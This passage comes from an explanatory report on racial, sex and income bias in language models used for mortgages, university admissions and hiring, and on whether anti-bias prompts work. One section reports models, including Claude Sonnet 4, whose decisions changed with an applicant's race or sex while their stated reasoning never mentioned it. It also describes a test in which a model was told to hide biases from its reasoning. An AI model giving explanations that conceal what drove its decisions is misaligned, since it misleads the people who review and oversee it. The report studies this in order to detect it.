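| Llama 3.1 70B | +13 | +32 | +1 | +16 |
| Mistral v0.3 | +20 | +14 | +27 | +1 |
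| Command R | −97 | +23 | −13 | +12 |
| Command R+ | +10 | +16 | +24 | +12 |

Cook and Kazinnik conclude that the expanded prompt generally reduced the differences, but when race was stated, it increased them for Llama 3.1 70B and Command R+. For Command R, it turned a large advantage for Black applicants into a disadvantage. So a lender can't learn how its system behaves by testing it with a one-line description. Even with the expanded prompt and race stated, each model gave most applicants the same rate under both racial labels, so the average differences come from a minority of cases.

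The direction of the racial gap also depended on the question. With the simple prompt, Mistral charged Black applicants with low credit scores more than White ones, but was more confident about approving the Black applicants. When the expanded prompt assigned Mistral the role of a White loan officer, it charged Black applicants 14 basis points more than White ones, compared with 7 when the role was a Black loan officer.

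For comparison with human lending, Cook and Kazinnik use Popick (2022), who found that minority borrowers paid 13.1 basis points more than White borrowers, or 6.5 after adjustment for the features of the loan and borrower. With race stated in the expanded prompt, four of the five models exceeded the adjusted figure. With the university, three did. (The paper's text says that those three exceeded 13.1, but according to its own figures only Llama 3.1 70B did.)

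How the models compare with human lenders depends heavily on which study of human lending one chooses. Hurtado and Sakong (2024), in *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, found almost no difference in cost between minority borrowers and otherwise identical White borrowers. Minority applicants did have less access to loans, even from the same loan officer. Automated underwriting was associated with a smaller difference in access and a slightly larger one in cost. Studies of real loans can also omit information that lenders had about borrowers, whereas the two applicants in Cook and Kazinnik's experiment were identical by design. The experiments show that several 2024 models treated identical applicants differently, but it is less clear that the models were more biased than human lenders.

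### Mistakes in reading a loan file

Both mortgage experiments asked models for a decision that most lenders would not delegate. Toles and colleagues tested a more typical task in June 2026, with 188 test cases based on 47 questions about synthetic loan files. They scored the answers with F1, a measure that gives partial credit for incomplete lists and penalizes wrong entries. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.8%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 80.7%, GPT-5.5 79.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 56.1%.

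Gemini answered 97% of yes-or-no questions correctly but scored 72.2% when it had to list transactions. It tended to include transactions that didn't belong, for instance by counting every wire transfer as international. Running the model again would not have fixed most of these errors. Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get a question wrong for one set of documents if it had got the same question wrong for another set as it was if it had got it right.

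The same tendency to include too much may help explain why the models flagged so many payments from people with non-English names as possibly foreign. They flagged 92.4% of names written in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, but 52.9% of the same names in Latin letters. They also flagged 46.4% of Spanish and French names and 15.7% of English names. American bank statements normally use Latin letters, so the 52.9% and 46.4% figures are a better guide to practice. Both are about three times the rate for English names.

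The experiment doesn't show that anyone would lose a loan, and the question was which deposits "could be" foreign, which invites guesses. Even so, a name is weak evidence of where a payment came from.

Toles and colleagues reduced the difference between English and non-English names by having models rate their confidence in each transaction from 1 to 5 and discarding any rated below 5. The average difference fell from 58.3 to 33.1 percentage points, and for GPT-5.5 it disappeared. Four of the nine researchers work for Tidalwave, a mortgage technology company that helped fund the study, so independent tests of this method would be useful.

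### Does writing style matter?

Complaints and messages to a lender's chatbot contain a lot of the customer's own writing. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite 1,000 real financial complaints in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social classes, without changing the facts. Three AI systems, including GPT-5-mini, then decided whether the customer should get money back. Complaints in styles associated with older, college-educated and wealthier people did slightly better, but no difference exceeded 0.5 percentage points.

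For individuals, wording mattered more. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, mostly for reasons unrelated to the social group that the style suggested. Some rewrites may have changed the facts, since two models that checked them flagged important changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of them. But the inconsistency remained in rewrites that neither model flagged. The study concerns complaints, so it doesn't show how often wording would change a loan decision.

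### Do newer models repeat the results?

Bowen and colleagues and Cook and Kazinnik used models from 2023 and 2024, which their developers have since replaced. A bank that downloaded one may still be running it, but the results may not hold for current models.

More recent tests of approval have instead found either no significant difference or one that favours minority applicants or women. Tripathy and Buckmann found no approval gap between Black and White names in open-weight models such as Gemma 3 12B, although those models still carried information about race internally. In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant difference in lending by race or sex. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 and QwQ-32B favoured minority loan applicants and that five models favoured women. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026) also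 found that most models chose women slightly more often for favourable outcomes such as loans. GPT-4 Turbo had earlier shown no significant difference by sex.

These tests did not repeat Bowen and colleagues' experiment, and none had the models suggest an interest rate, the measure on which all eight of the 2024 models had treated Black applicants worse. Tripathy and Buckmann and Vohra and Ravikiran signalled race by name. With names, even GPT-4 Turbo had an approval gap of only 1.3 points, which a smaller audit could easily miss. The newer results are good evidence against large approval gaps like GPT-3.5 Turbo's 32 points, but they don't show whether a current model would suggest the same interest rate for identical Black and White applicants.

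### Advice to borrowers

A chatbot that answers consumers' questions about money can influence whether they apply for a loan, although it can't refuse them one. A lender's records would not include people who decided not to apply.

In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues studied advice on saving and investing. They had about 1,000 Americans write requests for financial advice, then simulated what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's answers throughout their lives. Requests written by men led to about 5% more wealth at age 60 than those written by women, partly because GPT-5.2 advised the men to put more into shares.

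To find out why, the researchers added labels such as "I am a man" to requests that didn't reveal the writer's sex. About two-thirds of the difference in recommended investment in diversified share funds came from what men and women had written, and one-third from the label. Labels for race made essentially no difference. The researchers did not study advice about borrowing, which could differ between people even if a model gave them all the same investment advice.

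*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) covers an older model, GPT-4o, in India. The model assumed higher incomes for men than for women with otherwise identical profiles, and predicted that the men would gain more from its advice. Adding the person's district sharply reduced the differences in assumed wealth, but adding caste did not reduce the differences between men and women.

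## What do the experiments on university admissions show?

The main experiments have asked language models to admit or reject invented applicants. The models tended to favour women, racial minorities and applicants from poorer families, but the size of the preference varied widely between models. In the uses that universities have described publicly, a model reads or scores part of an application, and people decide whom to admit.

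### What the model does and what people do

Virginia Tech received 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025, 10.2% more than the year before. Each applicant writes four short essays. Two people used to score each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. Virginia Tech (2025) announced in July that a language model would replace one of the two readers. A second person now reads the essay only if the model and the first reader differ by more than two points. Admissions staff make all final decisions.

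The model can't reject anyone, but its score determines which essays get a second human reader. For example, if the first reader gives an essay 6, a second person reads it if the model gives it 9 but not if the model gives it 8. According to Fortune, the university trained the model on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric. If the training included earlier readers' scores, the model may have learned to reproduce their mistakes, and its scores would then tend to match those of a reader who makes the same mistakes. Virginia Tech says its researchers tested the model for accuracy and fairness, but the announcement doesn't include the results.

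Georgia Tech uses AI to read transcripts as a form of data entry, but some colleges may go further. In a letter of 7 September 2026, the House Committee on Education and Workforce cited press reports that colleges use AI to review essays, transcripts and recommendation letters, and other reports that some use it to make final decisions or are considering doing so. The committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to find out how common these uses are and how colleges check them.

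An older system, GRADE, scored whole applications to the computer science PhD program at the University of Texas at Austin. The department used it from 2013 to help choose students, Inside Higher Ed reported. GRADE was a conventional statistical model, not a language model. Waters and Miikkulainen explain in *GRADE* that it learned from past admissions to predict how likely the committee was to admit each new applicant. It gave reviewers a score and listed the features that had most influenced the score. According to a summary on downes.ca, these features included attendance at an elite university and the word "best" in recommendation letters, and the university said at least one faculty member looked over each recommendation.

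The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020, according to Texas Standard. That December, after a physicist criticized the program on Twitter, the department said in a statement quoted by the AI Incident Database that it was aware such systems could encode bias. Because GRADE learned from the committee's past choices, it would have reproduced any bias in them.

### Rich and poor applicants with the same record

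Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, tested how language models treat applicants' economic background. They generated 30,000 applicant profiles and used published statistics from the Common App, a shared application platform, to make traits occur together about as often as they do among real applicants. Each profile listed grades, an SAT score, and the numbers of activities, leadership roles and awards. It also gave the applicant's postcode, whether their high school was public or private, whether they qualified for a fee waiver (a sign of low income), and whether they would be the first generation of their family to attend college.

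Four small open-weight models (Gemma 2, Mistral v0.3, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1) acted as admissions committee members at 60 real American institutions. In 4.8 million prompts, the models answered only "admit" or "reject". In about 240,000 more, they also gave a short justification.

The researchers sorted the profiles into five equal groups by academic and extracurricular record, then estimated how much each trait changed the odds of admission among applicants in the same group. The odds are the chance of admission divided by the chance of rejection, so an applicant with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. An *odds ratio* of 5.75 would raise that chance to 39%, and one of 1.89 would raise it to 17%. In the table, the first figure in each cell comes from answers without a justification and the second from answers with one.

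| Model | First-generation applicant | Fee waiver | One group higher on academic record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 1.89 → 1.38 | 2.25 → 3.67 | 2.73 → 2.74 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 5.75 → 3.54 | 2.04 → 1.70 | 2.94 → 1.58 |
| Qwen2 | 10.30 → 7.22 | 1.86 → 2.10 | 2.45 → 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 | no estimate → 3.38 | no estimate → 2.10 | no estimate → 1.69 |

Llama has no first figures because it rejected nearly everyone unless it had to explain itself.

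All the models favoured poorer applicants over richer ones with similar records. Less direct signs of wealth had much smaller effects, mostly in favour of richer applicants. When the models gave no justifications, they slightly preferred applicants from richer postcodes and private schools.

Nghiem and colleagues conclude that explaining a decision strengthened the preference for poorer applicants. At first sight the table shows something else, because the odds ratio for first-generation applicants fell in all three models that allow a comparison, and the one for fee waivers rose in only two. But in Mistral and Qwen2, academic record also counted for less when the models explained themselves. Dividing the logarithms of the odds ratios shows how many steps up the academic scale an applicant's background was worth. For a first-generation applicant with a fee waiver, Mistral's answers without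 justifications give:

(ln 5.75 + ln 2.04) / ln 2.94 ≈ 2.3 steps

With justifications, the figure is 3.9. It rises from 1.4 to 1.6 for Gemma and from 3.3 to 3.7 for Qwen2. Background therefore counted for more relative to academic record when the models explained their decisions, though only Mistral changed much.

The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to label 60,000 of the model's justifications. According to these labels, 29% of the justifications treated not being the first in the family to go to college as a negative. Guidance on holistic review encourages colleges to consider hardship, but it doesn't treat a lack of hardship as a fault.

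### How far invented profiles can be trusted

These profiles contain no essays or recommendation letters, which might have given the models more information about an applicant's circumstances than a fee waiver does. With only nine facts, a model may give each one more weight than it would in a full application. In a related experiment, *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) collected 243,000 answers from six leading models about school counselling decisions. It found that the size of the bias depended on how precisely the prompt described the student and varied considerably between models.

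A university today would be unlikely to choose any of the models in Nghiem and colleagues' experiment. They date from 2024, have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and were poor at matching a college's standards. Mistral admitted more than 40% of applicants to colleges that accept fewer than 15%. Gemma admitted 74% of applicants to moderately selective colleges when the prompt gave a range for the acceptance rate, but 33% when it gave the exact figure.

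*Biases in the Blind Spot* tested seven newer models on 1,500 invented applications that included personal statements. A separate language model edited the applications to change the cues to race or sex, and the tested models reasoned before deciding. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and QwQ-32B admitted women more often than men, by 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points. Both Gemma 3 models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 admitted minority applicants more often, by 2.6 to 5.8 points.

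The researchers looked for influences that the models did not acknowledge, so these figures cover only cases where the models rarely gave race or sex as a reason. Grok 4.1 Fast has no admissions figures because it usually mentioned such traits, sometimes arguing that an applicant "adds diversity value". The edits may also have changed more than the intended cue. The gaps are in the same direction as those the study found in hiring and lending, so they are less likely to come from a quirk of the admissions files.

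### Scoring essays for personal qualities

Scoring an essay is closer to what universities use language models for. In *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, Lira, Gardner and colleagues (2023) studied 309,594 real applications from 2008 and 2009, each with a statement of up to 150 words about an activity or job. Research assistants and admissions officers read 3,131 of the statements and marked whether each showed any of seven qualities, such as leadership, perseverance and a wish to help others. The researchers then trained RoBERTa, an early language model that can classify text, to reproduce these judgements. Louis Hickman, one of the researchers, now leads the research behind Virginia Tech's essay reader, according to the university's *FAQs* (2025).

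The trained models agreed with admissions officers better than the officers agreed with each other. The average correlation was 0.60 between the models and the officers, and 0.28 between officers. The models' scores also differed little between demographic groups, by about 0.05 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.38 for standardized test scores. The main exception was that women scored higher than men on wanting to help others, as they did with the human raters.

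The scores were much less useful for predicting who would graduate within six years. On a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, they reached 0.56 or 0.58, depending on who had rated the training essays. The models could also misread a sentence badly, giving "I donated heroin to the children's shelter" a very high score for wanting to help others. Lira and colleagues recommend using such models to assist human readers, not replace them.

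Longer essays may reveal more about social background. Lira and colleagues cite earlier research on University of California applications, which found that household income was more closely related to the content and style of essays than to SAT scores. They suggest that personal qualities are spread more evenly across social groups than the topics students choose or the words they use. If so, a university would do better to have a model score essays for specific personal qualities than for overall quality.

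*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) tested GPT-4o on student essays that weren't written for admissions. When the model gave a guess, it identified the writer's gender correctly 86% to 96% of the time, and whether they were a native English speaker 75% to 87% of the time. For some sets of essays, its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it had identified them as non-native. The study didn't ask it to guess race.

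### When applicants use a model too

*Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (Alvero, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared essays that 59,723 University of California applicants wrote before ChatGPT existed with essays that four language models wrote in answer to the same questions. The models' writing most resembled that of applicants from private schools and applicants with college-educated parents. A model that gives higher scores to writing like its own could therefore favour those groups, even among applicants who wrote every word themselves. Xu and colleagues found such a preference in résumé screening, but nobody has shown that it favours these groups in admissions scoring.

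Many applicants now submit text written by language models. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. The programme banned AI writing, but detection software flagged at least one essay as mostly AI-written for 56% of applicants in 2025 (69% of international applicants and 39% of Americans). A study of medical school applications, *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays*, also found more signs of AI use among applicants who needed a visa, but no significant difference by gender or economic background.

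Application essays improved after ChatGPT appeared, especially in grammar, style and clarity. Yet in the 2023 and 2024 admissions cycles, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-point lower chance of admission, after adjustment for about 400 features of the application. That adds up to about 3.5 points for the typical applicant who used AI. The admissions office did not use an AI detector, but its staff could often tell which essays AI had written. In an experiment, they gave lower ratings to essays they believed were AI-written, even after adjustment for essay quality.

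Isley and colleagues also had a language model grade essays on seven dimensions, and weighted the grades to match admissions officers' ratings. The combined score correlated at 0.70 with those ratings. But for essays that the officers thought were very likely AI-written, the model's scores fell less than theirs. Replacing a human reader with such a model could therefore help applicants who use AI, among whom international applicants are overrepresented. Whether that would be fairer depends on whether the university wants to enforce its ban or to judge the finished essay.

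### Why fairness is harder to define

A lender can approve every applicant who is likely to repay, but a selective university has a fixed number of places and chooses a class as a whole. If its orchestra needs one oboist, it may admit one of two equally good oboists and reject the other. A paired audit tests decisions on individual files, so it can't show whether the university chose a good class.

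Disadvantage can also be a legitimate reason to admit someone. An SAT score of 1300 may be more impressive from a student whose school offered no advanced courses than from one with a private tutor, so the preference for poorer applicants that Nghiem and colleagues found is not necessarily a fault. But no university chose how strong this preference should be. Being a first-generation applicant multiplied the odds of admission by 1.89 with one model and by 10.30 with another, so a university that switched models would unintentionally change its admissions policy.

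Lending decisions can be checked against loan repayment, but there is no agreed outcome for checking admissions decisions. Lira and colleagues point out that colleges have no agreed list of what admissions should achieve, and the only outcome in their data was graduation. The odds of graduating were 1.3 times as high for students with two college-educated parents as for students with none, even after adjustment for test scores and activities. A model trained to maximize graduation rates could therefore learn to prefer students with college-educated parents, while a university trying to widen access might want the opposite.

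Vague ideas of merit have also been used to hide discrimination. Lira and colleagues recount that Columbia University began requiring a personal essay about a century ago, when admission by test scores was bringing in a growing number of Jewish students. Admissions officers read the essays for "good character" and did not have to explain their judgements.

### What US law says about race in admissions

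Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. The law covers nearly all American universities, including private ones, because they accept federal student aid or research grants. A separate law, Title IX, covers sex discrimination but exempts undergraduate admissions at private colleges, so it would not stop such a college from using a model that favours women.

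Until 2023, universities could give race limited weight to build a diverse class. Harvard's readers could consider it in an applicant's overall score, and the admissions committee could consider it again when trimming its provisional list. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that this violated Title VI and that a similar programme at the University of North Carolina was unconstitutional. The majority held that the universities' goals were too vague for courts to measure, that the programmes relied on stereotypes and had no end date, and that preferring some races must disadvantage others when places are limited.

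Under the Court's ruling, a university may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, if it bears on their character or on what they could contribute. The university may give credit for the courage an applicant showed in facing discrimination, but not for their race. It also may not use essays to bring back the racial preferences that the Court struck down. Alvero and colleagues describe essays about racial hardship as exempt from the ruling, which overstates the exception.

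A model breaks this rule if race changes its decision, but not merely by inferring an applicant's race from an essay, since human readers often learn the same thing. If a model gives two otherwise identical applications different scores because one is signed Shanice, it is doing what the Court prohibited, whichever group benefits. The gaps in *Biases in the Blind Spot* are therefore a legal risk, even though they favour minorities. Grok's remark about diversity would give a plaintiff written evidence. The other models would leave no such evidence, and the university might not find the problem without an audit.

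It is less clear how a court would assign blame. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private plaintiffs have been able to sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. A university could argue that it did not know about the model's preference or want it. That defence would be much weaker if the university had seen an audit showing the preference and kept using the model.

Title VI doesn't prohibit discrimination by income, so a university may give weight to poverty or first-generation status, as long as it isn't using them to select applicants by race covertly.

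A model might instead ignore race but mark down phrasing that is common among non-native speakers, and so reject more applicants from some ethnic groups. This would be disparate impact, which employment law covers under a different statute. For decades, the Justice Department's Title VI regulations also barred organizations it funds from using methods with discriminatory effects, even unintended ones. After *Sandoval*, only the government could enforce those rules, and in December 2025 the department removed them. Other departments, including Education, have their own Title VI regulations, which the Justice Department's rule did not repeal. But a rejected applicant who sued the university under Title VI would still have to prove that it discriminated on purpose.

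## Does telling a model not to discriminate work?

An employer or lender that finds a gap in a model's decisions can instruct the model to ignore race and sex. Anti-bias prompts cost almost nothing and have worked well in short, artificial tests. Bowen and colleagues found that adding one line about bias to the prompt closed GPT-4 Turbo's gap in mortgage approvals. Such prompts have worked less well in tests that look more like real hiring.

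### The early evidence that it works

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Claude 2.0, a model made by their company, Anthropic. They had a language model suggest 96 kinds of decision and write a question about each. They discarded questions that were poorly constructed or in which "yes" was not clearly good for the person concerned. The remaining 70 covered job offers, mortgages and scholarships, but also visas, parole and organ transplants.

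Each question described a person in about a paragraph and asked for a yes or no answer. The researchers filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which made 9,450 versions in all. In a second set, they gave only an age and a name, leaving the model to infer race and gender.

They recorded the probability *p* that the model's answer would be "yes", and converted it to log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The *discrimination score* compares each group with white 60-year-old men:

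score = the group's average log odds − the comparison group's average log odds

Tamkin and colleagues estimated the scores with a regression, but report that simple subtraction gave very similar results. A score of zero means no difference between the groups. If the comparison group has a 50% chance of a "yes", a score of +1 means the other group has a 73% chance. If the comparison group has a 95% chance, the same score means the other group has a 98% chance. Differences that look small in percentages are therefore easier to see in log odds when a model approves almost everyone.

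Without any instruction about bias, Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-binary people over men, and every other racial group over white people. It disfavoured people older than 60. The racial differences were smaller when the model could infer race only from a name, and for Black names the difference was not significant.

The researchers then tried ten additions to the prompt:

- three versions of a statement that demographic traits must not influence the decision, with the word "really" used once, twice or four times for emphasis
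- a statement that affirmative action should not affect the decision
- a statement that the law forbids considering protected characteristics
- an explanation that the personal details were there only because of a technical quirk, with a request to decide as if someone had removed them
- the previous two combined
- two requests to think aloud about avoiding bias, one of which also warned against favouring historically disadvantaged groups
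- a plain request to be unbiased

The legal statement, the "technical quirk" explanation and the combination of the two worked best, often bringing scores close to zero. Some other additions had a smaller effect. With either the legal statement or the explanation alone, the average score across seven traits was about 0.15, enough to turn a 50% chance into 54%. The model's answers still correlated at about 0.92 with its original ones, so it had not started giving everyone the same answer.

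This was good evidence that a prompt could reduce discrimination, but only for short descriptions. Tamkin and colleagues warned that longer documents such as résumés might give different results. They also rewrote the questions in other styles and found that changing the style could alter the score about as much as changing the instruction. For example, an emotional style made the differences larger, and a formal list of facts made them smaller.

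### Adding a company's own words

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether anti-bias prompts still worked when the model was given more text. They used just over 100 real résumés from IT workers and submitted each one under the names of Black and White men and women. The model had to recommend whether to interview the candidate.

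Every prompt included one of four instructions. The first was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. The second came from Tamkin and colleagues and ruled out discrimination both for and against disadvantaged groups. The third told the model to check whether a requirement the applicant didn't meet was necessary for the job. The fourth was a long statement of principles, which warned that a well-meaning system might favour one group, which would only replace one bias with another.

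In the simple test, the gaps were mostly close to zero. The researchers then told the models that the job was at Meta, gave the locations, and added several hundred words about the company's culture from its careers page. Each cell in the table shows the result of the simple test, followed by the result with Meta's text. The figures are averages over the four instructions, calculated from the study's detailed results. Negative gaps favour Black candidates or women.

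| Model | Approved | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 95% → 80% | −0.5 → −2.1 | −0.2 → −0.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86% → 53% | +0.7 → −10.3 | −0.9 → −2.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% → 83% | −0.5 → −3.8 | −0.2 → −2.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% → 40% | −1.9 → −11.6 | +0.3 → −6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% → 68% | −1.1 → −8.9 | −1.1 → −4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% → 49% | −0.5 → −8.4 | −0.7 → −2.6 |
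| GPT-4o | 75% → 59% | −1.1 → −6.6 | −3.8 → −6.1 |

Two exceptions in the simple test don't show up in the averages. GPT-4o favoured women by 6.8 points under the third instruction, and Mistral favoured Black candidates by 5.1 points under the fourth. With Meta's text, the largest gap for a single instruction was Mistral's 14.9 points under the third.

No instruction was best for every model. With Tamkin and colleagues' wording, the racial gap was 4.1 points for Mistral but 10.8 points for Gemini. Gemini did worst under the second and fourth instructions, the two that explicitly forbid favouring disadvantaged groups. The instruction also affected how many candidates a model approved. With Meta's text, Claude Sonnet 4 approved 59% under the legal reminder and 82% under the instruction to question the requirements.

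### A little reasoning, and a tougher standard

Karvonen and Marks next asked the models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer. With Meta's text still in the prompt, Gemini's racial gap almost disappeared. The researchers describe the bias as eliminated, which is too strong for GPT-4o. Its gap fell from 6.6 to 3.8 points, and it favoured Black candidates under all four instructions. (The Claude results aren't comparable, because the reasoning test used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

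The gaps returned when the researchers also told the models that the company could interview only 10 of more than 200 applicants, and that they should accept roughly the top 10%. The approval rate for Black candidates was then higher than for White candidates by 7.8 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7.4 with Gemini and 4.6 with GPT-4o. A gap in percentage points can understate the difference when a model approves few people. Under the third instruction, GPT-4o approved 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of White ones, an impact ratio of 0.5.

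Other studies suggest that asking a model for reasons does not reliably reduce bias. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on résumés that had no names but contained subtler cultural cues, and found that asking for reasons tended to increase bias.

### Why did the gaps appear?

Meta's careers page contains phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which a model might take as a request to favour minorities. When Karvonen and Marks removed those phrases from the prompt, the gaps in favour of Black candidates and women stayed about the same size. Text from General Motors and Palantir also produced such gaps. The diversity phrases therefore can't be the main cause, although the General Motors text includes a call to be inclusive.

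Another possibility is that the models already had these preferences, but the simple test was too lenient to reveal them. The models approved 75% to 95% of candidates in that test, so few candidates may have been close enough to the cut-off for a name to change the decision. The approval rate fell most for Mistral, Gemma 3 12B and Gemini, which were among the four models with the largest racial gaps. Asking for reasoning raised Gemini's approval rate to 87% and closed its gap, while the "top 10%" rule lowered the rate to 47% and reopened the gap. Karvonen and Marks didn't test this explanation, but these results are consistent with it.

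This can't be the full explanation, though. Gao and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash without company culture text or an anti-bias prompt. It approved 40% of candidates and gave the Black and White candidates different answers in about 8% of pairs, so many candidates were near the cut-off. The racial gap was still only 0.4 points. The two studies used different résumés and jobs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that something in Karvonen and Marks's longer prompts affected their results.

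The researchers included an anti-bias instruction in every test, so the instruction itself could even have caused the large gaps they found. The instructions didn't prevent those gaps, but the results don't show whether the gaps would have been larger, smaller or absent without them. Running the same test with no instruction would settle this.

### Stated reasons that leave out race and sex

An employer might not catch discrimination by reading the model's reasons. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning from the tests with significant gaps, using keywords and a review by GPT-4o, and found no case in which a model mentioned race or sex.

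They then examined Claude Sonnet 4, with its built-in reasoning on, in a test where it selected Black candidates and women for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the name and pronouns, but the reasoning never acknowledged either. Some of those decisions might have changed on a second run anyway, but chance would not explain why the changes went so consistently in one direction.

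In one example, the model evaluated the same résumé, with about 20 years of military IT work, under two names. It accepted Tamika Williams, with the explanation that her skills would transfer and her experience outweighed some formatting problems. It rejected Todd Baker, with the explanation that his experience was mostly military and the résumé's format was outdated. Each explanation is plausible alone, so a reviewer would have to compare the two to notice the contradiction.

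*Biases in the Blind Spot* automated this kind of search. A language model reads a sample of applications and suggests details that might influence a decision. The tested model then judges each application with and without the detail, and another model checks whether the tested model's reasoning cited the detail as a basis for the decision. The study counted an influence as unstated if it significantly changed decisions and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

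The hiring test reused Karvonen and Marks's résumés with seven models from 2025. Five models showed unstated preferences for women, and five for names or affiliations associated with Black people. These preferences amounted to roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for one applicant and as something good credit could outweigh for the other.

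The checking model agreed with human judges 84% of the time. When it erred, it usually counted a detail as stated when the judges did not. The researchers also instructed a model to apply 20 biases in each direction while keeping them out of its reasoning. Their method found 85% of these, so it misses some hidden biases. It also can't find a bias unless the first model suggests it.

Reading a model's explanations is therefore a poor way to rule out bias. An employer could find no mention of race in any of them even though the model's decisions have a racial gap of 10 points. A mention of race doesn't prove bias either. Grok 4.1 Fast's explanations of loan decisions often mentioned applicants' likely race but described it as irrelevant. The employer needs a paired audit to find out whether race affected the decisions.

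### Instructions that change the answer for everyone

An anti-bias prompt can make a model's decisions more similar across groups and still move them away from what the model would have decided without knowing the person's race or gender. Christian and Mazor (2026) measured this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They adapted 65 of Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios for GPT-4.1 and the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. Each scenario had eight versions that stated the person's race and gender and one that omitted them.

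The researchers told the models not to discriminate, to ignore race and gender, or to estimate what they would have decided without knowing either. All three instructions reduced the differences between groups somewhat, but both models still favoured Black people, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly under the second and third instructions.

In a fourth approach, the researchers added a version of the scenario without race or gender to the same conversation and told the model to consider only that version. This removed the significant differences between groups. The table shows how far the answers were, on average, from those the models gave when they had never seen the person's race or gender. The distances are in log odds, the scale Tamkin and colleagues used.

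| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Don't discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Decide as if you didn't know | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Consider only the version without them | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Every instruction made the distance larger. These figures show that the models could not reproduce the decision they would have made without the information, but not how many decisions changed. A model that is almost certain can move several units on this scale without switching from yes to no. Telling the models to ignore race and gender also made both more likely to say "yes" overall.

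Tamkin and colleagues would not have detected this kind of shift, because they measured the correlation between answers before and after the instruction, and a correlation stays perfect if every answer becomes more favourable by the same amount. They also used answers the model gave when it knew the person's race and gender as their comparison. An employer that adds an anti-bias prompt should therefore check the overall approval rate as well as the gap between groups.

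In some scenarios, though not all, the instruction reversed the model's preference, which is direct evidence of overcorrection. In a scenario about a scholarship, GPT-4.1 at first favoured men of every race. When told to decide as if it didn't know the person's race or gender, it favoured women by a larger margin. In the same scenario, Qwen went from slightly favouring women to favouring men by a larger margin when told not to discriminate.

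Overcorrection is a much less certain explanation for the gaps in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. Claude 2.0 already favoured women and minorities without any instruction. Tamkin and colleagues speculate that training meant to counter racism and sexism may have had too broad an effect, or that the people who rated the model's answers may have had unusual preferences.

A measure of fairness can also mislead if the model's answers change greatly whichever group is stated. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026) compared three kinds of anti-bias prompt with a baseline in job and news recommendations. It measured how closely a model's recommendations for a stated group resembled those for a user with no stated group. The fairest combination overall was a Llama model recommending jobs with an instruction about bias. The news recommendations also looked fair across age groups, but only because stating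 any age made them almost completely different from those for a user with no stated age.

### A sentence about diversity

Gerszberg and colleagues tested a vaguer instruction on models acting as hiring managers, telling them to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by judging all candidates fairly and without bias. They also tried asking the models to give reasons, and combining the two requests. None of the three prompts consistently reduced the differences between men, women and non-binary candidates, and some increased them. With one of the prompts, Llama 2 13B was up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the same résumé.

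When candidates had neutral names followed by pronouns, GPT-3.5's hiring rates did not differ significantly by gender. Adding the sentence that mentioned "diversity, equity, and inclusion" produced a difference far too large to be chance, possibly because the model read the phrase as a reason to prefer women. The prompts worked best on salary offers, where most of the models had favoured men.

The study appeared in 2026 but grew out of a 2024 thesis, and it tested models from early 2024 or before. The researchers also scored bias by statistical significance instead of the size of the difference, so in a large enough sample a tiny gap could count as severe. The study is good evidence that a well-meant sentence can backfire, but weak evidence of how often that would happen today.

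### Proxies, unequal qualifications and model updates

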